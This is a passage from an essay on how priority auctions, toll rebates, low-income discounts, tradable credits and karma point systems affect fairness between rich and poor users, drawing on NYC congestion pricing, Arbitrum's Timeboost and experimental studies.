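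Cook and colleagues found that drivers from richer and poorer neighbourhoods shared the speed gains broadly. But average speeds cover only the trips people still make, so they leave out anyone who gave up driving because of the $9 charge.

In October 2025, Ren, Ji and Chow still described the effects of New York's congestion charge on different groups as understudied, in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on these effects. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* found that visits from lower-income neighbourhoods fell by 4.31%, while visits from higher-income neighbourhoods did not change. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* found larger reductions in trips from higher-income neighbourhoods.

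The first study measures activity in the charging zone, while the second estimates changes in travel across the city by bus, subway and other means. The second presents its income comparison as descriptive, not causal. The first is more informative about who stopped going to the zone, and its result is what one would expect if $9 matters more to poorer people. The lost visits were not necessarily trips to work, as the first study cites evidence that commuters switched to public transport while people cut back on shopping and other optional trips.

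The charge also depends on how people travel. Passengers pay 75 cents for each taxi trip and $1.50 for each trip in a ride-hailing car, so a return journey by ride-hail adds $3, compared with $9 for a private car. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) call this inequitable and relatively ineffective, since private cars make up a minority of traffic in the zone. Consistent with their concern, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% between 2025 and 2026, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%, according to SparkyData.

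New York offers low-income drivers a discount on its congestion toll and spends the revenue on public transport, which may matter more to poor residents than traffic speeds.

### When first come, first served becomes a race

On Arbitrum, as on financial exchanges, serving people in order of arrival favoured firms that could pay for speed. Arbitrum started selling priority to replace the race to arrive first.

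Arbitrum processes transactions for Ethereum, a blockchain that people use for digital money and automated trading. A computer called the sequencer decides the order of transactions, and until April 2025 it processed them in the order they arrived.

Suppose the price of a digital coin rises from $100 to $101 on a large conventional exchange. For a moment, an automated exchange on Arbitrum may still sell it for $100. The first firm to buy there and sell on the conventional exchange makes $1 a coin before fees, and its purchase pushes up the price on Arbitrum. Traders call this arbitrage. *Transaction Ordering Auctions* (2023) models the extreme case, in which whoever comes second gets nothing.

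When a millisecond can decide who gets the whole profit, firms have a reason to pay for faster connections and computers. They can also flood the network with transactions in the hope that one arrives at the right moment. *Buying Time* (2023), which proposed the original Timeboost, argues that an auction would put this money to better use, because the network can spend the bids on improvements but gains nothing when firms spend on speed.

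Booking bots create the same kind of race for concert tickets and restaurant tables. A person who refreshes a page by hand cannot keep up with software that sends a request the instant booking opens. In 2016 the United States banned using software to get around ticket sellers' purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under that law in 2021, accusing three New York ticket brokers of using bots and fake accounts to buy tickets for resale. Fans who bought resold tickets still had to pay the market price, but to a broker instead of the venue or the artist.

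Personal agents could make speed decide who gets served first in many more queues, even if nobody resold anything. Junctions that serve whichever self-driving car asks first could have the same problem if some cars' software sends requests sooner or repeats them more often. Marketplaces where agents favour the first acceptable offer also reward speed.

### How Timeboost works

Timeboost sells a head start over everyone else on Arbitrum, one minute at a time.

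1. Firms deposit money in advance. For the first 45 seconds of each minute, they can send sealed bids for the following minute.
2. A second-price auction with a reserve price decides who wins.
3. The system uses the remaining 15 seconds to record the result on the blockchain.
4. During the next minute, the sequencer executes the winner's transactions as soon as they arrive. It holds everyone else's for 200 milliseconds.

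If a rival's transaction arrives 20 milliseconds after a price change, the sequencer executes it at 220 milliseconds. The winner can arrive at any time before that and still go first. Speed still matters among the other firms, because the sequencer takes their transactions in order of arrival.

The winner's advantage comes entirely from delaying everyone else's transactions, since the winner's own travel no faster than before. The EU's internet rules would not allow a provider to delay other traffic for a paying website. A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters to someone sending money to a friend, but it can cost a trader the whole profit.

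### Three winners

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) examined 494,608 Timeboost auctions in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, a study they later extended to April 2026. Three companies won 99.74% of them. Two, Wintermute and Selini Capital, are trading firms that specialise in arbitrage. The third, Kairos, buys priority and resells it.

Forty bidder addresses took part over the year, but the average auction drew only 2.43 bids. The winning bid averaged almost two and a half times the price the winner paid, so in many rounds the second-highest bid was clearly not close to the winning one.

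Priority also did not guarantee that a trade would go through. About 30% of the 48.5 million priority transactions failed, which means that the network processed them without completing the trade. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the express lane instead of removing it. In their data, however, the share of transactions that failed across the whole network fell from 13.83% before Timeboost launched to 12.61% afterward, though these figures do not show that the auction caused the fall.

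Some of the failures came from reselling the same advantage to several customers. In one case, Kairos sent six priority transactions close together. The first two succeeded and the other four failed, although each would have succeeded on its own. A customer who buys priority from a reseller may still be behind the reseller's other customers.

The auction also sold priority before anyone knew when it would be useful. On average, winners sent priority transactions in only about 11% of the blocks (small batches of transactions) during the minute they had bought. Other users' transactions were delayed throughout that minute, even when the winner sent nothing.

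For the same reason, bids were a poor guide to value. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi, 2026) compared bids with estimated arbitrage profits and found that the two were only weakly related minute by minute, but more strongly over longer periods. Bidders could tell when market conditions were good but struggled to predict what a particular minute would be worth. These were specialist firms bidding for something with a measurable cash value. A personal agent might do worse if it had to guess in advance how much its user would mind waiting.

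### How resale lowered the price

Kairos buys priority a minute at a time, splits each minute into auctions of about a tenth of a second, and also sells access by subscription. Firms can therefore pay for priority when they see an opportunity, without buying a whole minute.

On February 12, 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding in the main auction or cut their bids sharply, and began getting priority through Kairos. Kairos then won nearly every auction at close to the reserve price. Arbitrum raised the reserve price six days later, but for a time nobody would pay it, and Arbitrum lowered it on February 25.

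After the switch, winners paid 14.8% of their own bid on average, down from 62.7%. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that the average price of a minute fell to $5.65, when it had usually been between $10 and $30.

After resale began, the same two firms remained dominant and estimated total profits stayed much the same, while Arbitrum earned less. Mamageishvili and colleagues think weaker competition is the best explanation, but they do not claim that the firms agreed to stop competing. If resale had made the market more efficient by giving each moment of priority to the firm that could use it best, they would expect a wider range of traders to take part and total profits to rise. Wintermute and Selini pay Kairos privately, so it is unclear how much of the money Arbitrum lost went to the traders and how much to the reseller.

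A second-price auction rewards honest bidding only when bidders act separately. In the earlier example, Ana would pay up to 50 cents for a turn, Ben 30 and Chloe 20. If Ana and Ben both buy through one reseller, it can enter a single bid of 50 cents in its own name and pay Chloe's 20 cents instead of Ben's 30. If Chloe weren't bidding, it would pay only the reserve price.

### From trading firms to personal agents

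The danger of weak competition applies most directly to AI agents. A crossing may have only two or three cars waiting, and a few companies may supply most people's agents. If one company bid for both Ana and Ben, it could lower the price without either of them knowing. Ana and Ben might benefit as buyers, but a city that planned to use the revenue to compensate people who wait would have less to pay out.

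How easily priority could be resold would depend on what was for sale. A reseller could easily buy up hotel bookings or computing time and sell them on, but would find it much harder to resell a turn that belonged to a particular car and had to be used within a few seconds.

Extreme concentration like Timeboost's is less likely among households. Arbitrage firms want priority all day, and coming second can be worth nothing to them. Most people are in a hurry only some of the time, and losing at a crossing delays them by a few seconds. On I-405, where people bought priority for ordinary reasons, almost half of the users paid for it once a year. The nearest equivalent to Wintermute might be a rich commuter whose agent bids high at every crossing by default.

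Timeboost also cannot show whether auctions favour wealth over need, because a dollar of profit is worth about the same to one trading firm as to another, and none of the bidders had to go without necessities to pay for priority.

The price of a single auction was low, so the three winners did not necessarily win because they were the richest bidders. Arbitrum collected about $7.1 million in total, or roughly $14 an auction. Buying every minute of the day would have cost about $20,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a trading firm. The winners probably also had better price predictions, faster systems and enough money on other exchanges to complete their trades. The data include bids and results, but not how much each advantage contributed. A limit on spending might have let more firms win if capital made the difference, but probably not if skill did.

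## Can a system that uses money protect people who can pay little?

A system that uses money can compensate poorer people for waiting and limit how long they wait. But it can rarely give them priority when they need it most, because richer people can still outbid them. Low-income discounts help more with this, but the operator has to find out what people earn.

In the earlier example, A earns $20 an hour and B earns $100. Waiting would hurt A three times as much as B, but B bids 20 cents and A bids only 12. B therefore goes first and pays the operator 12 cents, while A gets nothing for waiting.

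### Paying the driver who yields

In Lin and Jabari's scheme, connected vehicles (cars that exchange data with each other and with the crossing) buy priority directly from the cars they delay. Each car reports its user's value of time, which the system multiplies by the seconds that car would save by going first. The car with the higher result goes first and pays the other.

Lin and Jabari compared two rules for setting the payment. Under an equal split, the winner pays half of what the turn is worth to it, so B pays A 10 cents. Under a proportional split, the winner keeps a fraction of the turn's value equal to its share of the two drivers' combined value. B accounts for 20 of the combined 32 cents, so it keeps 12.5 of its 20 cents and pays A 7.5.

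An equal chance of going first for free would be worth 6 cents to A and 10 cents to B. The equal split gives each of them 10 cents, so A receives the whole gain from putting B first instead of choosing at random. The proportional split gives A 7.5 cents and B 12.5 cents. In calculations with the San Diego survey data, the equal split helped drivers with low values of time most, and the proportional split helped those with high values most.

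Lin and Jabari also considered what would happen if drivers could opt out and use an ordinary crossing. Everybody eventually abandoned the plain auctions, because each group that left made the auction worse for those who stayed. The system of direct payments did not lose all its drivers in this way.

An agent can gain by lying under either split. Under the equal split, B's agent could claim that the turn was worth only 14 cents, still win, and pay 7 cents instead of 10. Under the proportional split, A's agent could claim 18 cents instead of 12 and collect about 9.5 cents instead of 7.5. When Lin and Jabari let simulated drivers misreport, direct payments still worked well for users. They left the effect on the gap between rich and poor for later research, but warned that direct payments might not narrow it.

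### Fair pay or a standing role?

The cleaner in the earlier example, who always yields at 40 crossings each working day, would wait about seven hours a year more than under a lottery. If the other drivers value their time at $30 an hour, she receives about 2 cents for each five-second wait under the equal split. That comes to about $208 a year, or $30 for each extra hour of waiting.

The payment for giving way is good for someone who earns $20 an hour, but she still gives way every day because she has less money, so the arrangement does not meet Mladenović and colleagues' demand for equal access. Sandel objected to line-standing outside Congress even though the line-standers were also paid.

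A right to refuse would help. In Lin and Jabari's opt-out version, a driver who doesn't want to trade keeps a chance of going first without paying. But refusing would cost the cleaner $208 a year, which she would miss more than a manager would. She also needs a connected car to get paid, and people with little money tend to drive older cars.

Drivers could not earn much by getting in the way on purpose. A driver with the median value of time in the San Diego data would pay about 1.7 cents to save two seconds, so yielding might earn around a cent. A hundred such payments would hardly cover the cost of running the car. Deliberate obstruction is a greater risk in booking systems, where an agent could reserve hotel rooms its user didn't want and wait for other agents to pay it to give them up. A non-refundable deposit would make this less attractive.

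A pricing rule can also remove the opportunity to profit by driving around just to collect payments. In *Envy-minimizing pareto efficient intersection control with brokered utility exchanges under user heterogeneity*, Lloret-Batlle and Jayakrishnan (2016) designed a traffic signal system in which users compensate one another for delays, and they show that nobody can profit this way. The payments balance, so the system needs no subsidy.

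### Choosing payments that reduce envy

Lloret-Batlle and Jayakrishnan set the payments to minimise envy. Lloret Batlle's 2017 dissertation, *Peer-to-peer and Collaborative Consumption of Supply in Transportation Systems*, explains that an allocation is envy-free if no user would prefer another user's outcome at the current price. It treats users as the effective owners of their places in a queue, so someone who jumps ahead owes money to those they pass.

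If B pays A less than 6 cents, A would rather go first and pay that amount. If B pays more than 10 cents, B would rather wait and collect the money. Any payment from 6 to 10 cents is therefore envy-free, and both of Lin and Jabari's rules produce payments in that range.

The test measures envy by willingness to pay, so it protects people less than its name suggests. The ordinary auction also passes it. A would gain nothing by paying 12 cents for B's turn, so A does not count as envious, even though A gets no compensation and waiting harms A three times as much as it would harm B. Lloret Batlle did not examine social equity in depth.

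### Returning the revenue

An operator that collects the money can also give it back. If A and B shared the 12 cents from their auction equally, A would get 6 cents, which is what an equal chance of going first is worth to A. But A's bid sets the price, so A's agent could raise the rebate to 9 cents by bidding 18. Rebates should therefore come from a pool so large that no single bid noticeably changes the bidder's share.

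A toll lane shows who gains from equal rebates. Suppose 100 commuters each take 30 minutes to get to work. Of these, 75 are low-paid and value a minute at 20 cents, and 25 are high-paid and value it at $1. The city then charges $4 to use one lane. The high-paid commuters use it and arrive in 20 minutes, while the others take 32 minutes in the free lanes. The city splits the $100 in tolls equally, so each commuter gets $1 back.

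A low-paid commuter loses two minutes, worth 40 cents, and receives $1, so comes out 60 cents ahead. A high-paid commuter saves time worth $10, pays $4 and receives $1, for a gain of $7. In general, a traveller comes out ahead if

r > τ + v(t₁ − t₀)

where r is the rebate, τ is the toll the traveller pays, v is their value of time, and t₀ and t₁ are their travel times before and after the toll. Someone who avoids the toll and loses little time will usually meet this condition, provided that most of the revenue goes back. If running the system used up more than 60% of the money here, low-paid commuters would lose.

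Low-paid commuters would also lose if they could not avoid the toll. One who paid the $4 and saved ten minutes, worth $2 to them, would still be $1 worse off after the $1 rebate. *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) similarly concludes that equal rebates would make simulated road charges fairer but would not guarantee that everyone gained or that poorer people gained proportionally more.

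Refunds that differ between people can do better. In *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) prove that if tolls reduce the total cost of travel time, some set of refunds leaves every user at least as well off as before and does not increase inequality. One such refund pays each person whatever the toll system has cost them in time and money, plus an equal share of the total saving.

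In the toll-lane example, the time saved is worth $220 more than the time lost, or $2.20 a person. A low-paid commuter gets a refund of $2.60, which is 40 cents for the two lost minutes plus the $2.20. A high-paid commuter has already gained $6 after paying the toll, so they pay a further $3.80 instead of getting a refund. Everyone then gains $2.20, and the refunds minus the further charges equal the $100 collected in tolls.

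To calculate these amounts, the operator has to know each person's income, value of time and route. Jalota and colleagues assume it does, and describe their results as the theoretical limit of what refunds can achieve. *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity* (2024) suggests using income as a stand-in for value of time when setting tolls. Asking users' agents for the figures would give them a reason to exaggerate.

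Refunds also cannot remove every inequality in travel. Jalota and colleagues give an example in which rich commuters have a short road to themselves and poor commuters use another route. Tolls cannot make the rich commuters' trip faster, so taking money from them would leave them worse off. A scheme that must leave no one worse off can therefore only redistribute money among the poor commuters, who still lose a larger share of their income to travel.

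New York spends its congestion revenue on public transport. According to the MTA, the city's transit agency, 80% goes to subways and buses and 10% to each of two commuter railways. In September 2026, the MTA's *Congestion Relief makes for better transit* put the funding for the agency's 2020–2024 investment plan at $15 billion. The spending helps the many poorer New Yorkers who travel by subway or bus, but does little for someone who has to drive to a night shift.

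### Discounts for people on low incomes

If A pays half price, A's agent can bid 24 cents for a turn worth 12 cents to A. That bid beats B's 20 cents, and A pays 10. At full price, A goes first only if waiting hurts A more than five times as much as B, and at half price the threshold falls to 2.5 times. A would need an 80% discount to cancel out the income gap.

The operator could get the same result by doubling A's bid, as Roocroft and Rinaldi do for cyclists. But their payment rule could reward lying, because it bases the price on the highest bid that was below the winner's before any multiplying. Suppose the turn is worth only 8 cents to A, B bids 20 and a third driver bids 5. An honest bid from A, doubled to 16, loses to B. If A's agent claims 11 cents, the doubled bid of 22 wins. B's bid of 20 doesn't count towards the price because it is above 11, so A pays 5 cents for a turn worth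 8. Charging A half of B's bid, or 10 cents, would make the lie unprofitable.

New York offers drivers on low incomes half off its $9 daytime toll, but only after their first ten trips in a calendar month. The MTA's *Low-Income Discount Plan* is open to vehicle owners who reported income of $50,000 or less the year before, or who are enrolled in a qualifying assistance programme. Someone who drives in on 20 weekdays pays $135 instead of $180, a quarter off. Someone who makes eight trips to visit a relative in hospital pays the full $72. The plan therefore doesn't help people who drive in only occasionally, even when their trips are urgent.

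Paperwork can also reduce take-up. Applicants need a tax return and wage statements, or proof that they receive assistance. The MTA advertised in 46 newspapers in nine languages before the toll began, but drivers who saw the advertisements still had to complete the application. A personal agent with access to its user's tax records could complete it for them, which would make it more useful to a low-paid driver than an agent that only bid well.

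San Mateo County in California gives low-income residents $100 of credit for its express lanes. Jalota, Lazarus and colleagues (2022), in *Credit-Based Congestion Pricing*, report that the average toll on another express lane in the region peaked at about $4.80. The credit would cover about 20 trips at that price, but only six at $16, the toll at which their simulation of the San Mateo lanes came close to matching real traffic.

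They then looked for the best combination of toll and credit. They added eligible drivers' time costs to other drivers' time and toll costs, and subtracted the revenue. Even when they gave eligible drivers' costs ten times the weight of everyone else's, the best credit was zero, because they assumed value of time was proportional to income. Saving a poor driver ten minutes therefore had little value in their calculation. Cook and Li found much smaller differences in value of time on I-405. If San Mateo drivers are similar, the credit is worth more than it appears in the simulation.

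In a simulation by Jalota and colleagues, about 17% of drivers were eligible for a credit. When they counted only eligible drivers' costs, the best policy was a large credit and a toll high enough to keep most other drivers out of the lane.

At traffic lights, too, the effects of priority depend on how many people have it. In *Priority Pass*, Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024) simulated a pass that gives its holders extra weight when queues compete for a green light. Suppose the number of passes in a queue counts for 70% of its score and the number of cars for 30%. A queue of four cars, three of them with passes, scores 3.3 and gets the green light ahead of a queue of ten cars without passes, which scores 3. When few drivers had passes, holders gained a lot and others lost little. As more drivers got them, the gains shrank and the harm to everyone else grew.

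Riehl and colleagues present the pass as a way to buy time, but a city could also give it to people with a proven need, such as patients on their way to dialysis. It would work best if few people held it, so giving one to everyone on a low income might not help them much.

### Credits that people can sell

Under a tradable credit scheme, a regulator decides how many credits to issue, gives them to people to spend on road use, and lets people trade them with each other. The regulator keeps no revenue. In theory, it can achieve any distribution of costs and benefits through the initial allocation, as *Assessing the impacts of tradable credit schemes through agent-based simulation* (2025) explains.

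Suppose A is poorer than B, and each gets ten credits a week. One credit buys one priority turn, and credits trade at 15 cents. A turn is worth 12 cents to A, so A sells all ten credits to B for $1.50, and B gets 20 priority turns. Although A got the credits for free, using one means giving up 15 cents. That is the same price B faces, but 15 cents matters more to A. Giving both users equal credits is in effect giving them equal cash, and B can still more easily afford to go first.

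A may still prefer credits that can be sold. Under the earlier assumptions, 15 cents does A 7.5 units of good and waiting does 6 units of harm, so forbidding the sale would leave A worse off on an ordinary day. But A gets this gain by giving up the fast service. Jalota and colleagues note that lower-income people typically benefit from tradable credits by travelling less and selling what they save, or by spending the credits on alternatives to driving. San Mateo's credit pays only for tolls, so residents benefit only if they use the fast lane. In a model in *CARMA* (2022), the best toll gave the entire fast lane to high-income commuters, while points that nobody could sell divided it in proportion to each group's size.

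Trading also takes effort. People have to estimate how many credits their trips will need, sell any surplus before it expires and buy more when their plans change. Lin and Jabari assumed that this would cost users about a tenth of what they earned. They expected users to enter their travel plans themselves, but an agent that can read a calendar could now do much of this work.

Agents could also speculate in credits. *Market Design for Tradable Mobility Credits* (2021) found that small fixed fees discouraged undesirable trading without much loss of efficiency, and worked better than fees proportional to the size of the trade. But a fixed fee takes a larger share from people who sell only a few credits at a time. A 5-cent fee would take a third of what A got for a single credit. With income effects included, overall welfare was only marginally higher under tradable credits than under congestion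 pricing.

### Limits on what money can buy

A maximum wait protects people regardless of their budget, but limiting how long a light stays green does not always guarantee one. Riehl and colleagues allow at most 120 seconds of green before another phase must get a turn, and Roocroft and Rinaldi allow 40. Where two one-way streets cross, this also limits how long anyone faces a red light. With three or more phases, two streets full of high bidders could keep taking turns while a third street waited. Carlino and colleagues' system bids make this less likely, but a high enough bid can still beat them.

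Santos and colleagues' free turn after a set wait would be safer, but how much it limits the auction depends on traffic. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds and a crossing serves 30 cars a minute. If two cars a minute reach the limit, 28 turns are left to sell. If heavier traffic raises that number to 25, only five are left, and the auction has almost no effect. The fewest turns are therefore for sale when people most want priority, which protects low bidders but also holds up a rich driver with an emergency.

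A designer could also limit how many later arrivals may go ahead of each car, the kind of reversal that Ghori and colleagues count. If the limit were five and each car took two seconds to cross, paid priority could add at most ten seconds to anyone's wait.

The operator could instead keep some turns or places out of the auction. If it drew lots for one turn in four, A would go first in one turn out of eight without paying. This gain is small and comes at random times. In a booking system, the operator would also have to stop people from entering the draw through several agents.

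A toll can speed up the paid lane while slowing the free ones. The San Mateo simulation had one express lane and three free lanes. Without a toll, a quarter of drivers used each lane. With a $20 toll and no credits, only 7% used the express lane, and the rest crowded into the free lanes. The express lane was then 14.8 minutes faster than the free lanes. A law that only required a free alternative would allow this, so the law would also need to set a speed standard for the free lanes.

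### What each repair requires

The table measures efficiency by total willingness to pay.

| Repair | What the operator must know | Cost in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to those who yield | Which car gave way to which | Small if agents are honest, but lies can put the wrong car first |
| Equal rebate | Who has already claimed | Small, apart from administration |
| Tailored refund | Income, value of time and route | None in theory |
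| Low-income discount | Identity and income | Some higher bidders wait |
| Tradable credits | Identity, to issue each person's share | Time and fees spent on trading |
| Maximum wait | Each car's waiting time | Higher bidders wait, mostly at busy times |
| Free reserve | Identity, if one person can send many requests | Some turns go to lower bidders |

Some of these losses in efficiency do not reduce wellbeing, as when a discount sends A ahead of B. But a large enough discount would also put A first if A were going shopping and B were late for surgery, because the operator knows A's income but not how urgent either trip is.

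A city that did not want to collect incomes could combine direct payments with a maximum wait. The cleaner would get money each time she gave way, and nobody could hold her up for more than a minute. But she would still have to outbid the other driver to go first on the morning of a job interview.

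## Can points that money cannot buy replace prices?

Points can replace prices where the same people repeatedly join the same kind of queue and each is sometimes in a hurry and sometimes not. They work badly for one-off requests. They also give no extra help to people whose needs are always high, unless somebody gives those people more points.

### How karma works

Each user of a karma system holds a balance of points. When two users want the same turn, they make sealed bids in points, and neither can bid more than they hold. The higher bidder goes first and pays. The system then shares the payment among all users, so people who yield build up points for later. A user's balance changes according to

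k(t+1) = k(t) − p(t) + g(t)

where k(t) is the balance in round t, p(t) is what the user pays (zero if they yield), and g(t) is their share of everyone's payments. Points only move between users, so the average balance never changes.

Suppose A, who earns $20 an hour, and B, who earns $100, meet four times. Waiting does either of them 6 units of harm when they are in a hurry and 2 when they aren't. Each starts with 10 points, and whenever one of them spends points, the system splits those points equally between A and B.

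| Round | Harm of waiting (A, B) | Bids (A, B) | Goes first | Points afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 2 | 4, 0 | A | 8, 12 |
| 2 | 6, 2 | 4, 0 | A | 6, 14 |
| 3 | 6, 6 | 4, 6 | B | 9, 11 |
| 4 | 2, 6 | 0, 4 | B | 11, 9 |

In round 3 both are in a hurry. B has yielded twice and has the points to bid more, so B goes first, spends 6 points and gets 3 back, which leaves 14 − 6 + 3 = 11. The four waits cause 12 units of harm, compared with an average of 18 if coin tosses had decided who went first. In a money auction, B would have won every round, because B would never bid less than 20 cents and A would never bid more than 12. The waits would then have caused 20 units of harm, all to A.

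### Why users save their points

Points have no use outside the queue, so a user who isn't in a hurry loses nothing by bidding them unless the points will be useful later. Elokda and colleagues illustrate this with a fast lane that has room for half of all commuters. Each commuter gets one token to use on one of two days and has an even chance of being in a hurry on each day.

Suppose the lane is worth 5 to a commuter in a hurry and 1 to anyone else. A commuter who isn't in a hurry on Monday would gain 1 by using the token that day. If the commuters who are in a hurry use theirs on Monday, a saved token guarantees a place on Tuesday, which is worth 3 on average. Even if nobody else bids on Monday and everyone competes on Tuesday, a saved token gives a 50% chance of a place, which is worth 1.5. Saving is therefore better whatever the others do. This holds whenever the lane is worth more than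 three times as much to people in a hurry as to everyone else. When the ratio is smaller, honest bidding is still each commuter's best response to honest bidding by the others.

A designer who hands out fixed numbers of tokens has to know how often people are in a hurry. In a karma system, the number of points needed to win adjusts to demand. Spent points go back to users, so the system can run indefinitely and someone who wastes their points can recover.

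A money bid is roughly h/λ, the harm of waiting divided by the harm of losing a dollar. A karma bid has roughly the same form, but λ is the harm the user expects later from having one point fewer. That harm depends on the user's balance and how often they expect to be in a hurry, not on their salary. A karma bid therefore compares a person's need today with their need on other days, and is a poor guide to whether one person's need is greater than another's.

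### What the model predicts

In their 2022 model, Elokda and colleagues pair users at random from a large population. Waiting usually does a user 1 unit of harm, but occasionally it does 10, as on the day of a flight. Users often know a day ahead that waiting will be more harmful.

The model centers on a stationary Nash equilibrium, where no user could do better by bidding differently, given how everyone else bids. In this equilibrium, individual balances rise and fall, but the share of users with each balance and level of urgency stays the same, so a good bidding rule today is still good next month. Elokda and colleagues prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for any average balance. They leave open whether there is only one, and whether users who learn from experience would reach it.

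When the average balance is 10 points, users in the computed equilibrium bid sparingly, but bid more when they are in a hurry. Those who are short of points and expect an important trip tomorrow bid nothing today.

Elokda and colleagues then simulated 200 users through 1,000 contests each. When users cared about the future, karma did almost as well as an all-knowing controller that always served the more urgent user, and it shared turns much more evenly.

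The result depends on how far ahead users look. Users who care only about the present bid everything they have. If each winner's bid goes directly to the loser, all the points end up with one person at a time, and contests among everyone else are decided at random. Sharing the winning bids among all users prevents this. But users who value the distant future as much as the present save too much, bidding one point when they are in a hurry and nothing otherwise. As a result, a large balance no longer helps people who have yielded often, and many urgent users have no points at all.

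When half the users were patient and half were not, the patient ones accumulated points and went first somewhat more often. A small tax on balances removed the difference. It took 0.005k² points from a user with k points (0.5 from a balance of 10, 2 from a balance of 20) and shared the proceeds equally.

### An experiment with 400 people

People may not bid as the model assumes. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 400 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They played 50 rounds in 20 groups of 20. In each round, the software paired them at random and gave each person an urgency level, which was the score for winning that round. They had ten seconds to bid. Winners gave up the points they had bid, and the software shared those points among the group.

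Everyone started with 9 points and could hold up to 18. Participants received $1.50 plus a bonus based on their score, and those who did not drop out earned $9.61 on average.

The researchers varied the value of winning and the bids people could make. In half the groups, winning was worth 5 in about half the rounds and 1 in the rest. In the other groups, it was worth 9 in about a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest. Some groups let people bid any number of points they held, while others let them bid only zero or half their balance. The table compares each group's score with the expected score under random allocation. The last column gives the expected gain from always serving the more urgent person.

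| Urgent rounds | Permitted bids | Average gain | Range across five groups | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, worth 5 | Zero or half the balance | 5.1% | 2.1% to 9.7% | 33% |
| Half, worth 5 | Any | 5.4% | 0.8% to 9.1% | 33% |
| A quarter, worth 9 | Zero or half the balance | 10.7% | 3.3% to 17.3% | 50% |
| A quarter, worth 9 | Any | 8.3% | −0.9% to 13.5% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than they would have with a lottery, but they captured only about 15% to 21% of the possible gain. Karma may have helped more when urgent rounds were rare and important, but the evidence was weak. Overall, restricting the bids made no significant difference.

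Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by how well they did and compared each tenth with the same tenth in simulated lotteries. All but the lowest tenth did better under karma, which they describe as a benefit to 90% of participants. However, this ranking compares karma's weaker players with the unlucky players in a lottery. The median participant in the third-lowest tenth still scored about 2% less under karma than a lottery would have given them on average.

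The better-performing half scored 24% to 32% above the lottery's expected score, while the other half did about as well as the unluckier half of lottery players. The lowest tenth were mostly people who had stopped playing. The software bid zero for these 23 people, so their points piled up while others took the turns. Without them, the lowest tenth did no worse than under a lottery. A real system would also have members who stopped paying attention, and a default bid of zero would put them at a disadvantage.

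The researchers had planned to judge fairness by how widely scores varied. They dropped this measure because a scheme in which everyone did equally badly would have counted as fairer than one in which everyone did better, but by different amounts. That is a good reason, but they still chose their main test of fairness after registering the study.

The most common mistake was bidding too much in rounds that weren't urgent. The worst performers bid about the same whether or not a round was urgent. Skill made a large difference. In one version, the median gain was 37% for 28 graduate students from a game theory class and 13% for the online participants. People whose bids were off by about one point on average got nearly the full theoretical gain.

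Software could make up for most of this lack of skill. Elokda and colleagues suggest that a person could decide whether to bid while a bot chooses the amount. At a crossing, an agent would have to make both decisions, and it would still need to know whether its user was in a hurry.

The experiment could not test whether karma protects poor people from rich ones, because every participant was equally likely to have an urgent need and nobody could use their own money to get ahead.

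### Food banks that bid with shares

American food banks already use a system much like karma. Members of Feeding America, a national network of food banks, bid "shares" for donated food, and the highest bidder gets the food and gives up the shares it bid. At the end of each day, the network redistributes the spent shares among its members in proportion to the number of clients each one serves.

The economist Canice Prendergast analysed the system in a 2022 study, which Elokda and colleagues cite as evidence of significant gains in food banks' participation and in how freely donations moved. In their 2025 paper, they add that the people involved trusted the system and thought it fair. Food banks usually spent only a small part of their shares each day and saved the rest for times when other donations were scarce. Prendergast had assumed in his model that they would spend everything daily,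 so the saving is useful evidence that real bidders behave as karma requires.

However, food banks are close to ideal users of points. They are known organisations that expect to take part for years, and one could not easily pose as two. They also bid for many kinds of food, so some of the benefit may come from letting each choose what it lacks. By contrast, two drivers at a crossing want the same thing and may never meet again.

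### Google's market for AI chips

Automated bidders already spend internal credits at Google, where teams compete for the chips that train AI models. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allocates several hundred thousand chips and updates its prices about once a minute. Staff submit jobs and rank them within their team. A bidding program then works down the list, estimates what each job will cost and bids on the team's behalf. Users can set a maximum price for a job, but most keep the default settings.

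For one popular type of chip, jobs occupied 93% of the market's supply, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. Jobs that used spare capacity without any assigned priority ran on 33.5% of the chips in the conventional pool and under 6% in the market. This is a comparison of two existing pools, so differences between their jobs could explain part of the gap.

One of the market's rules would also be useful for personal agents. A team can bid an amount only if it could keep spending at that rate for the next two hours, which stops it from using its whole balance in one burst.

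Unlike karma, Google's credits are a regular income from administrators, who deliberately give some teams more than others. Google sets the total buying power of each business unit, and the unit's administrators divide it among their teams. Each credit is worth the unit's buying power divided by the number of credits it issues per hour. If a unit with a buying power of 1,000 issues 100 credits an hour, each is worth 10. If it issues 200, each is worth 5, so a unit cannot get more chips by issuing more credits.

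Administrators can give one team more credits without taking any from another, which Sivan and colleagues count as an advantage. But other teams' credits then buy less, because the number of chips stays the same and the team with extra credits can bid prices up. Giving extra karma to a person with greater needs would likewise reduce what everyone else's karma could buy, even if nobody's balance fell.

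Sivan and colleagues also criticise a different system called Karma, which gives priority to whoever has used the least computing capacity and treats all requests as equally valuable. That criticism doesn't apply to the karma described here, because bids let users show which requests matter most to them. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes a version of Karma that guarantees each participant part of their own share, and notes that this version still has no formal analysis.

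### An equal budget for every agent

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency. Agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to private datasets and high-priority slots for running tasks. The operator could issue more of the currency from time to time.

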